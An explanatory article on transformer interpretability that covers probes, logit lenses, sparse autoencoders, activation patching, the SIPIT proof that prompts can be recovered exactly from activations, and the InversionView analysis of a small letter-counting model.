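# Recovering token identity, occurrence counts, positions and facts from transformer residual-stream activations

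## Residual-stream activations and how information is read from them

A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. In between, it represents the text only as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. An activation is the vector at one layer for one position in the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to use activations to derive statements that a person can check, such as that a certain word appeared in the prompt or that it had already occurred twice. A procedure that does this is called a readout, and the model that produced the activations is called the target model.

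### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A decent language model will continue the unfinished sentence "Rome is old and Rome is in" with "Italy". A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. If each word here is one token, the sentence has seven. A decoder-only transformer, the kind behind most chat assistants, processes all seven positions in parallel, but the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. The vector computed at "old" therefore cannot contain information about the second "Rome".

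The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of fixed length, in a table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives that length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The table has one row per distinct token, so both occurrences of "Rome" get the same embedding, and the embeddings don't yet show which came first.

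Older models such as GPT-2 solve this with a second table that has one vector per position, which they add to the token embeddings. The starting vector at the fifth token is the embedding of "Rome" plus the vector for position 5. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the starting vector. When an attention layer compares two positions, it first rotates the vectors it is comparing, one pair of coordinates at a time, through angles proportional to their positions. Rotating one by 5θ and the other by 7θ leaves a relative turn of 2θ, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. Activations therefore contain position from the start when position vectors are added, but with rotary encoding the two "Rome"s are still identical when they enter the first layer, and any trace of position has to come from what attention adds afterwards.

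Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, each with four learned matrices Q, K, V and O. For position t, a head computes a score against every position s up to and including t:

score(t, s) = (Q h(t)) · (K h(s)) / √d

Here h(t) is the vector at position t and d is the length of the head's own internal vectors, often 64 or 128. Rotary encoding acts at this point, on Q h(t) and K h(s). A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights a(t, s) that sum to one, and the head's output at t is

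O × (sum over s ≤ t of a(t, s) V h(s))

In the example, a head at "in" might put nearly all its weight on the second "Rome" and copy over whatever part of that vector V and O pick out. Q and K determine where the head reads from, while V and O determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are separable.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) follows. It is a small network that the model applies to each position on its own:

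MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. An MLP has no access to other positions, but it can turn what is already at a position into something new. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the retrieval of stored facts as one of the jobs that MLPs often do.

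Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. If hₙ is the vector after layer n and h₀ the starting vector, then

hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

The residual stream is this running total, kept separately at each position. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can mostly be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Barez and colleagues omit it too. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at "in" by an unembedding matrix U to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

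Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector halfway through the model may still hold its token's identity alongside much else. Individual coordinates need not mean anything, however. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A readout therefore has to look for directions in the space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions. As a result, directions overlap, and a readout aimed at one variable can pick up traces of another.

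Reading the output of one attention head before the model adds it to the stream partly avoids the crowding. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) read several activations this way. At a token such as "in", the stream holds the sum of everything added so far, while a single head's output holds only what that head gathered. A finding from one head's output therefore covers only what that head passes on, and the stream at the same position may hold much more.

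Some current models have no single stream at all. An architecture called hyper-connections keeps several streams in parallel, stacked in a matrix X, and updates them by

X(next) = B X + C F(A X)

where F is the attention or MLP part, A blends the streams into one input for it, C spreads its output back over them, and B mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek-AI built a constrained version into the open-weight models of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *GHC* (2026) lists several other recent models with a simpler variant in which B leaves the streams unmixed. Where B does mix them, an early layer's contribution no longer just sits in a total, because every later layer blends it again. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly.

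### Four things to recover

A researcher might want to recover four kinds of information from the vector at the second "Rome". The first is the token's identity, "Rome" rather than "Cairo". The second is its occurrence count, which is two at this point. The third is its position, which is fifth in the sequence, though in a longer text position might instead mean the number of characters since the last line break. The fourth is a fact about the subject, in this case that Rome is in Italy.

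Identity, count and position are properties of the text, so anyone who has the text can check a readout of them by counting. "Italy" appears nowhere in the seven tokens, so if the vector carries the fact, it came from the model's weights. A readout of the fact is harder to check, because a procedure that recovered only the word "Rome" from the vector and got the geography from another source would give the same answer.

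### Probes, lenses and sparse features

The most familiar readout is the probe, a small supervised model that predicts one chosen variable from activations. To build one for counts, a researcher runs the target model on many texts, stores the activation at each token, labels it with the true count and fits

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and g is the identity for a number or a softmax for a choice among classes. This is a linear probe. The target model stays frozen throughout. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, a linear map can recover the count, or something that goes along with the count, from the activation.

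A count probe can score well by picking up position, because a token that has occurred five times tends to appear later in a text than one that has occurred once. A probe can also memorise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of, say, 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. One baseline is the same probe on a network with random weights. Another is a control task, in which the researcher gives words random labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

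A large nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, but it is then hard to tell whether the activation already encoded the count or the probe computed it from other information there. Belinkov reports that some researchers prefer the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activation contains, while others prefer the simplest. The first group seems to be interested in whether the information is present, and the second in how easily it can be extracted. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that a variable is absent, since the activation may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read.

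The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation,

logits = U hₙ

and lists the tokens that come out on top. At "in", a researcher might watch "Italy" climb the list from layer to layer. Where this works, it works because every layer adds to the same vector, so that a vector midway may already resemble the final one. But nothing forces a middle layer to keep to the format of the last, and when it doesn't, the lens returns noise although the information may be there.

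*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses this by fitting a correction for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues object that such a lens leans towards the model's eventual output and can hide the intermediate steps. They also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which replaces the fitted correction with an average derivative, which measures how much a small change in the intermediate vector changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones. All these lenses return single tokens, which suits "Italy", but a count of two has no obvious token unless the model is about to output a number.

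With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody has to choose the variable in advance. It is a second network that compresses nothing; it re-describes each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W h + b),  ĥ = D z

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises error in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength in z, a feature. A person or another model labels a feature based on the texts where it is strongest, for example as "second mention of a city". This label is a guess from examples, so it needs to be tested separately.

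In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a limitation shared by the logit lens and the SAE. Both express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary, which consists of tokens for the logit lens and features for the SAE. Information that the SAE's features don't capture may still be in the activation, in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their own method uses a verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words.

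### Changing the activation

Probes, lenses and SAEs do not change the target model's computation, so on their own they cannot show that the model uses the information they find. To show that, a researcher has to change an activation and observe the effect on the output.

Activation patching does this with two runs. Suppose the second prompt is "Cairo is old and Cairo is in". The researcher stores the activation at the second "Cairo" at some layer, runs the Rome prompt again, puts the stored vector in place of the one at the second "Rome", and lets the remaining layers proceed. The effect is

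M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is some number computed from the output, such as the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Egypt". A large effect shows that something in that vector, at that layer and position, matters to the answer. It does not show what. The swap replaced the city's name along with its country and everything else the vector held. A researcher can narrow this down by choosing prompts that differ in only one respect, or by patching only the component along a probe's direction.

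Ablation removes instead of swapping. The crude version sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts. A finer version deletes one direction w and leaves the rest:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If w comes from a probe for country and the model stops answering "Italy" after w is deleted, the deleted direction was contributing to that answer. If nothing changes, the direction may still have been contributing, since a second copy of the information or another route through the model may have preserved the behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes two ways an intervention can fail. It may be incomplete, so that the model can still recover the property, or it may be unselective, so that damage to a correlated property produces the effect.

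Steering adds a direction:

h′ = h + α v

The vector v can be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, such as texts about Egyptian cities and texts about Italian ones. The number α sets how strongly v is added. If adding v at "Rome" changes the answer to "Egypt", the direction can affect the answer. This is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, because a large α may produce an activation that no real text would, and adding v can change several features at once.

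### Reading by inversion

Probing looks for a chosen property in the vector, whereas inversion looks for the inputs that would have produced the vector. Huang and colleagues define the information in an activation as what those inputs have in common. Suppose the activation at "in" stays the same when "old" is replaced by "big" but changes when "Rome" is replaced by "Cairo". Then it encodes something about the city and nothing about the adjective. If replacing "Rome" with "Milan" or "Naples" also left it unchanged, the matching inputs would have Italy in common, and the vector would encode the country but not the city. If only one input could have produced the vector, the vector determines the whole text. Since different inputs rarely give exactly the same vector, Huang and colleagues accept any input whose activation lies within a small distance ε of it (the ε-preimage).

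Inversion doesn't require researchers to guess the variable beforehand, and they can check each candidate input by running it through the target model and measuring how far the resulting activation is from the original vector. However, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. If a search misses a whole group of matching inputs, the vector will look more specific than it is. Like a probe, inversion also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

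### Present, decodable, used

People often confuse three claims about an activation. One is that information about a variable is present, meaning that the vector depends on the variable's value, so someone with unlimited resources could learn something about that value from the vector. A difference in the ninth decimal place would be enough, even if it were too small for any later layer to respond to.

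A second claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a given readout recovers it. This claim is specific to the readout, since a nonlinear probe can recover a count that the logit lens does not at the same layer.

The third is that the model causally uses the information. Showing this requires an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way, because information can be decodable without being used. For example, a probe may well recover the word "old" from the vector at "old" after the last layer, but that vector cannot affect the prediction after "in" because no attention remains to move information between positions. Activations can also influence the output when a probe recovers little from them, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such activations in image models that count objects.

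It matters that the model's behavior changes in the predicted way, because almost any sufficiently rough change to an activation will make a model worse at its task. A drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence about one particular variable. To address this, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares equal-sized ablations of features that the probe and the model share, features that only the probe relies on, and random features. For a count, the test can be more specific. If a researcher changes only what a readout identifies as the count, from two to three, a model that uses it should then answer "three".

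## Exact recovery of the input tokens: the SIPIT algorithm

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a decoder-only transformer. This isn't obvious, because the last-token activation has a fixed length however long the prompt is, and some parts of a transformer send different inputs to the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean, so adding 5 to every coordinate of its input has no effect. The paper also introduces SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the activations at all of its positions.

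### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s; θ) for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Fix a vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, draw the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

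s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts at once. "With probability one" leaves room for exceptions, in the way that a dart has probability zero of landing on one exact point of the board although the point is there.

The proof takes two prompts, say "Rome is old and Rome is in" and "Cairo is old and Cairo is in", and treats the weights as the variable:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

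The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Every component of the transformer is real-analytic in its weights, which means that near any point a convergent power series gives its value exactly. Matrix products are polynomials, softmax consists of exponentials and a division, and layer normalisation includes a small constant that keeps it from dividing by zero. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are real-analytic too, and so is h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. (A function that is merely continuous could be zero over a whole region and positive elsewhere.)

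One setting of the weights with h above zero is enough to rule out "zero everywhere", and trained models don't have to resemble it. The Rome and Cairo prompts both end in "in" and first differ at position 1. For these prompts, we can switch off everything except one attention head in the first layer. We set that head to put nearly all its weight on position 1 when it computes the last position's output, and to copy a direction that the embedding of "Rome" has and the embedding of "Cairo" lacks. The two vectors at "in" then differ. If the prompts differ in their last token or in their length, we can switch off every layer and give the two last tokens, or the two last positions, different starting vectors.

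The probability that random initial weights make this pair collide is therefore zero. There are finitely many pairs of possible prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume, so the probability that at least one pair collides is zero too.

Training might still push the weights into the collision set. One step of gradient descent on a loss L is the map

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. This map is real-analytic as well, and the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is nonzero except on a set of measure zero. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the step can stretch and bend a small region of weight space but can't flatten it into a set without volume. The weights therefore still follow a distribution with a density after the step, and after every later one. The argument also covers training on mini-batches.

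### Exceptions, and what rounding does

Models used in practice easily meet some of the assumptions, such as a width of at least four and at least one attention head per layer. The requirement that activation functions be real-analytic is more restrictive. GELU and SiLU, which most current models use in some form, meet it, but ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, does not. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up 18 well-known models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and all of them qualified.

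Collisions are easy to make by hand. If two vocabulary tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes none of the model's activations. Two identical position vectors can also cause a collision if the other weights suppress all other position information. Quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, can also make different vectors equal.

All real models round to some degree. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to the last-token activation at every layer but stresses that it concerns idealised real numbers. The proof also doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both common in training. With finite precision, some prompts must share an activation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,256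 tokens, there are more than 2^67,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, and the model accepts much longer ones. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so it would be more useful to know whether ordinary prompts ever collide.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text corpus and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, which took about five billion comparisons for each set of activations. They tested models from six families (GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories) and found no pair with a distance at or below their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. The smallest distances they report for four of the models are as follows.

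| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's final layer and 1.136 for Mistral's, so those two entries may be wrong, but the values in both places are far above the threshold. The closest pairs that the researchers inspected in Llama and Mistral were code snippets that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

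Random prompts are rarely similar, so the researchers also tested a harder case. They took the ten prompts whose activations lay closest to another prompt's, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared all the continuations. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

The distances in the table grow with depth, and it's tempting to conclude that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss's measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen models suggest a duller explanation. The activations themselves get longer with depth, often sharply so in the last layers, and once von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the vectors, they stayed roughly stable. He found no exact collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deep layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none at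 4 bits either, but they rounded the weights and left the activations alone.)

Natural text may also miss the worst cases. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) constructs pairs of different sequences whose final vectors get closer as the sequences grow. Its measurements on Gemma 7B show that these vectors become too close to distinguish in floating point.

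### SIPIT step by step

SIPIT requires a copy of the model and the activation vector at each position in one layer. The activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so anyone who already has the earlier tokens can try each vocabulary token in turn, run the model, and see which one reproduces the observed vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt "a b". At the first position, SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares the three resulting vectors with the observed one. Only "a" matches, so SIPIT keeps it and tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" at the second position. Only "a b" matches, so SIPIT recovers the whole prompt in at most six checks.

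Because of rounding, the algorithm treats two vectors as matching if they lie within a small tolerance ε of each other. Only the correct token will match if the error in the observed vector is at most ε and ε is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens at that position.

For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, SIPIT needs at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 checks. A search over whole prompts would have 50,257²⁰ candidates, or about 10⁹⁴. SIPIT needs far fewer checks because it identifies each token before moving to the next, so the numbers of candidates at each position are added rather than multiplied.

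A million runs of a model are still slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. It puts a trial vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and computes the gradient of the mismatch between the resulting activation and the observed one. It uses the gradient to move the trial vector in a direction that reduces the mismatch, then tests real tokens whose embeddings are near it. The gradient affects only the order of the candidates, so if it points the wrong way, SIPIT takes longer but still finds the right token.

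### Accuracy and running time

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The same algorithm with a random candidate order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds, so using the gradient to order candidates made it about 139 times faster. A third method, HardPrompts, took 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. This comparison is less informative because HardPrompts was designed to find prompts that match images, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective to use it here.

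The method also worked on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each model and tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or about 270 candidates for Llama. In another test on GPT-2 with 100-token prompts, random token sequences took less time than sentences from Wikipedia (107 seconds against 129), which suggests that the method does not rely on filling gaps with plausible English.

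Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that adjusts the trial vector for up to a fixed number of steps before testing any real tokens. It then takes the nearest tokens in embedding space, runs the model on them one by one, and accepts the first that reproduces the observed activation. If none does, it returns the nearest token.

On ten-token prompts from web text, the new method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, it recovered 97.5%. On 100 prompts given to both methods, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

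In 417 of the 542 errors, the correct token began with a space. The tokens missed most often were very common ones, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close to many others, so a trial vector that is slightly off ends up nearest to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms have embeddings that are farther from their neighbours, and the search rarely missed them. In all of these errors, the activations contained enough information to identify the correct token, but the search failed to find it.

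The method can also detect its own errors without the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the model on each chosen token and measured how far the result was from the observed activation. The accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts. After a wrong token, it jumped and kept rising because every later position started from an incorrect prefix. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated errors for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

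### When only the last vector is available

Both methods need the model's weights and the activations at every position. Exact recovery is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because each vector only needs enough information to identify its own token given the tokens before it, which is about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The theorem implies that even the last vector alone determines the whole prompt. But with only that vector, a guess for the first token can't be checked until all the other tokens have been guessed too, so the search again covers 10⁹⁴ sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

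Other methods have recovered the text only approximately. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate a last-token activation into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. On Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens, this recovered roughly half the words. The score for overlapping words fell from about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens to about 0.36 for 64, while the topic was preserved much better. In one example, the output changed "the 37th Academy Awards" to the 80th and 18 films to 14. Some of the correct words may be good guesses by the second model, although performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues trained the small network on activations paired with unrelated texts.

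### What injectivity means for interpretability

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right in a narrow sense: if the last vector determines the prompt, it also determines every property of the prompt, including how often "Rome" occurs and whether the number of commas is prime.

But the result helps little with any particular variable, because injectivity makes all of them present at once and so can't distinguish the ones the model keeps track of. The theorem holds even for a freshly initialised network, which hasn't learned anything. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly uses a more practical standard, under which a model counts as invertible only if someone can find the inverse function.

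An activation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Mistral's top choice for the next word was "dog" every time, yet no two of the last-token vectors in its final layer were closer than 3.494. If vectors this far apart can give the same top choice, a distance of 0.001 in the first layer is no evidence that later layers respond to it. The ε-preimage is one remedy, because it treats inputs with nearly the same activation as equivalent.

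### Does token identity fade with depth?

*TIDE*, a paper from Apple (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the theorem. It argues that standard transformers look up a token's identity once, at the input, and can lose it afterwards. The researchers gave a Llama-type model with a billion parameters template sentences that differed in one token, such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The average distance between the two tokens' activations stayed close to zero through most of the layers and rose only towards the end. The paper calls this closeness contextual collapse and defines it as a distance of at most some tolerance δ.

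Their argument for why it matters concerns the MLP. Suppose that an MLP's outputs can differ by at most L times the difference between its inputs, and that the task calls for outputs a distance C apart. Then for at least one of the two tokens, the error is at least

(C − Lδ) / 2

With δ = 0.01, L = 10 and C = 1, the outputs can be at most 0.1 apart, so one of them misses its target by at least 0.45. A larger L would allow this pair's outputs to be farther apart, but would also amplify every other small difference, including noise.

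None of this contradicts injectivity, because a distance below δ need not be zero. But the paper also makes a stronger claim, that once the middle layers erase the distinction, it is "permanently lost to all subsequent computation". This would be true if the two vectors became exactly equal, because the two sentences are identical up to the token in question, and every later layer would then compute the same thing for both. However, Jaiswal and colleagues' measurements show the distance growing again in the last layers, so the distinction must have survived in the middle layers, however small it was.

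The near-zero distances may also make the earlier collapse in *TIDE* look more severe than it was, because they don't account for the length of the activations. As von Strauss found, activations often get much longer in the last layers, and distances between them grow with their length. Each MLP in a Llama-type model receives a rescaled copy of the activation, so distance relative to the vector's length is a better measure of the difference in the MLP's input. The late rise in *TIDE* may therefore be partly an effect of length.

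Other studies give some independent support for a weaker version of the claim, which is that token identity seems to become harder to read with a simple method, even though SIPIT can still recover it by running the model on candidates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes recover a word's identity well in early layers and less well in later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes for the token do worst around the middle of the network, partly recover, then decline again near the end. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that the representations of similar tokens often overlap in the deeper layers of a Llama-type model.

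The best evidence on whether this blurring of token identity harms the middle layers comes from restoring the identity. Jaiswal and colleagues trained models with extra embedding tables that add a token-specific vector at every layer. With 24 such tables, the average score of a billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 63.7. That fits their account, but the tables also add many parameters and give rare tokens more training signal. With eight tables, the prediction loss fell by 0.704 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by only 0.068 on the most common tenth. Much of the gain may therefore come from better embeddings for rare tokens rather than from restoring an identity that the middle layers had blurred.

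## Letter counts in a small transformer: the InversionView method

InversionView, Huang and colleagues' method, collects many inputs whose activations are close to a single observed vector and looks for what those inputs have in common. SIPIT, by contrast, looks for the one prompt that gives exactly the observed activations. The simplest test case for InversionView is a small transformer that counts letters. The right answer is easy to check there, and the researchers could follow the count from one position to the next.

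### Near matches instead of exact ones

Let z be the activation under study, which the target model computed from some query input. Let f(x) be the activation that the model computes at the same layer and component for another input x, and let X be the set of valid inputs. The ε-preimage of z is

B(z, ε) = { x in X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where D is a measure of distance. An input has several positions, so it belongs to the set if the activation at any one of them lies within ε of z.

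If ε were zero, the set would usually contain only the query and any texts that begin the same way. A larger ε also admits inputs whose vectors differ slightly from the query's. These are included because later layers can read large differences more easily than small ones.

Looking only at the ten nearest inputs, without a threshold, can mislead. Huang and colleagues also trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and examined its vector at the plus sign in "982+347=". The nearest inputs all began with 98, which suggests that the vector encoded the first two digits. But no two inputs gave vectors at the plus sign more than 0.0184 apart, so any ε above that admits every input. When the researchers replaced the vector with its average over many inputs, the model's output distribution hardly changed (the KL divergence, a standard measure of such changes, stayed below 10⁻⁶), so although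 the vector contained the digits, the model made no noticeable use of them there.

For their small models, Huang and colleagues use normalised Euclidean distance,

D = ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖

which divides by the length of z because activations are longer in some layers than in others. For GPT-2 small they use cosine distance,

D = 1 − (f(x) · z) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖z‖)

which compares only the directions of the two vectors. They set ε to 0.1 in both cases. No theory gives this number. They first look at inputs sorted by distance, then choose a threshold that summarises what they see, and they revise it if the algorithm it suggests makes no sense.

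### Generating candidates and checking them

To find members of the preimage, the researchers run the target model on many inputs and store each activation with its input and its location in the model. They then train a language model, called the inversion decoder, to generate the input that produced a given stored activation. Six MLP layers first process the activation together with a learned vector that identifies its location. Each attention layer of the decoder can then attend to the result as if it were an extra token.

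A single two-layer decoder, trained on 100 million examples, was enough for all the activations in the letter-counting model. Later decoders for larger models have had billions of parameters, as in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

The decoder is trained to reproduce the original input, so its samples tend to be too similar. To increase the variety, Huang and colleagues raise the temperature, which divides the decoder's logits before the softmax, so that less likely tokens come up more often. They also add random noise to the activation before the decoder receives it, with a standard deviation one tenth of that of the activation's coordinates.

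Next, they run every sampled text through the target model, measure the distance from z at each position and keep the smallest distance for each text. Samples within ε belong to the preimage. The researchers also keep some of the others, because these show which changes move the vector away from z. A person then reads both groups and writes down what the texts in the preimage share.

Huang and colleagues also tried using the language model Claude 3 for this last step on the addition task. It found the main pattern in almost every case, but sometimes wrote that a pattern "always" held when the samples it was given contained an exception.

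### Correctness and completeness

Every input that InversionView places in the preimage belongs there, even if the decoder is mediocre, because InversionView computes the distance from the target model's own activations. In the counting task, about two thirds of the decoder's samples at normal temperature fell within ε, averaged over the places studied, and the distance check removed the rest. The decoder also sometimes writes the wrong answer after the colon, but this is harmless because the answer comes after the positions of interest and cannot affect their activations.

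Completeness is harder to establish, because the decoder may miss whole groups of matching inputs. A decoder that gives such a group a low probability incurs a high loss on it during training, which makes these gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Huang and colleagues tested for gaps in the decoder's coverage on the addition task, which has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 inputs. For each of eight randomly chosen activations, they computed every input's distance from the activation and the probability that the decoder would generate that input. They found no input within ε that had a disproportionately low probability. At normal temperature and without noise, the decoder was unlikely to generate some inputs near the edge of the preimage, but doubling the temperature or adding noise made them much more likely.

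Eight activations from one model are a small sample, and the same test is not feasible for letter counting. Strings with nine copies of each of three letters can be arranged in about 228 billion ways, and other letters and shorter strings add more. In such cases the researchers write counter-examples. If they think a vector encodes a count of three, they construct an input with a different count and check that its activation lies outside the preimage. This was true of every counter-example they tried. The result supports the hypotheses they tested, but the preimage could still contain a group of inputs that nobody thought to try.

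### The counting task

A typical input is "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The letter after the bar is the target letter, and the model has to predict the last character, which is the number of times it occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. Huang and colleagues generated 600 strings for every set of three letters, or 1.56 million in total, and trained the model on three quarters of them.

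The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its activations have 64 coordinates. It answered 99.53% of the test strings correctly.

In the first layer, the head at the target letter attends to earlier copies of that letter, so this is a natural place to look for a count. Huang and colleagues read the residual stream there before and after the MLP. In one example, the target was "g", which had occurred three times. Before the MLP, every sample in the preimage had "g" as its target, but the count was imprecise, with some four-g strings closer to the query than a string with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's remained within ε.

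In another example, with seven a's, the nearest sample with eight a's was at a distance of 0.065 before the MLP, well inside the threshold. After the MLP, the nearest was at 0.158.

The MLP has no access to other positions, so the vector before it must already have contained the count, in differences too small to detect at ε = 0.1. A loose preimage is therefore poor evidence that the model can't use a variable, since the next component may amplify such small differences.

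In the second layer, the head at the colon attends almost entirely to the target letter. Its output still encodes the count but largely loses the letter's identity. The samples for the "g" query now include strings whose target is "c" or "m", as long as the target occurs three times. This makes sense because the model only needs the count to predict the next character.

The letter has not vanished completely, and how much of it a researcher sees depends on ε. For the query "muaummmm|m:", in which "m" occurs five times before the bar, the samples that Huang and colleagues show fall into these groups:

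| Distance from the query | Target letter | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.035 | m or t | 5 |
| 0.037 to 0.075 | also a, c, g, h or z | 5 |
| 0.124 to 0.158 | various | 6 |
| 0.18 and above | various | mostly 3 or fewer |

With a threshold of 0.03, the vector would seem to encode a count of five and narrow the letter down to two possibilities. With a threshold of 0.1, which falls in the gap between the second and third rows, it would seem to encode only the count and the rough length of the string. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second ignores smaller differences.

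### Patching from both ends

So far this is a story about what the vectors contain. To test whether the model uses the count in this way, Huang and colleagues changed a single letter before the bar so that the correct answer changed too. Turning one "v" into a "c" in the string above, for example, lowers the answer from 8 to 7. They then patched activations from the changed string into the run on the original one and measured

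LD = logit(original count) − logit(changed count)

LD starts positive because the model favours the original count. It becomes negative once enough patched activations indicate the other count.

Three head outputs could carry the count: the first layer's output at the target letter, the first layer's output at the colon, and the second layer's output at the colon. Huang and colleagues patched them one at a time, leaving each patch in place when they added the next, and credited each output with the further drop in LD that its patch caused. They did this twice, once starting from the first layer and once starting from the second.

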